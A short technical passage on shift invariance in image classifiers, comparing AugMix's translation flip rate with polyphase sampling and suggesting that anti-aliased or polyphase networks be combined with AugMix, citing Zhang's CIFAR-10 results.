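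AugMix still leaves some label changes that a redesigned network can prevent. Its translation flip rate of 25 means that about 2.8% of one-pixel steps change the label, whereas polyphase sampling reduces this to zero for cyclic steps. An engineer can also train an alias-free or polyphase network with AugMix. Zhang's CIFAR-10 results suggest that this combination is worth trying, since blurring and shifted training images worked better together than separately.
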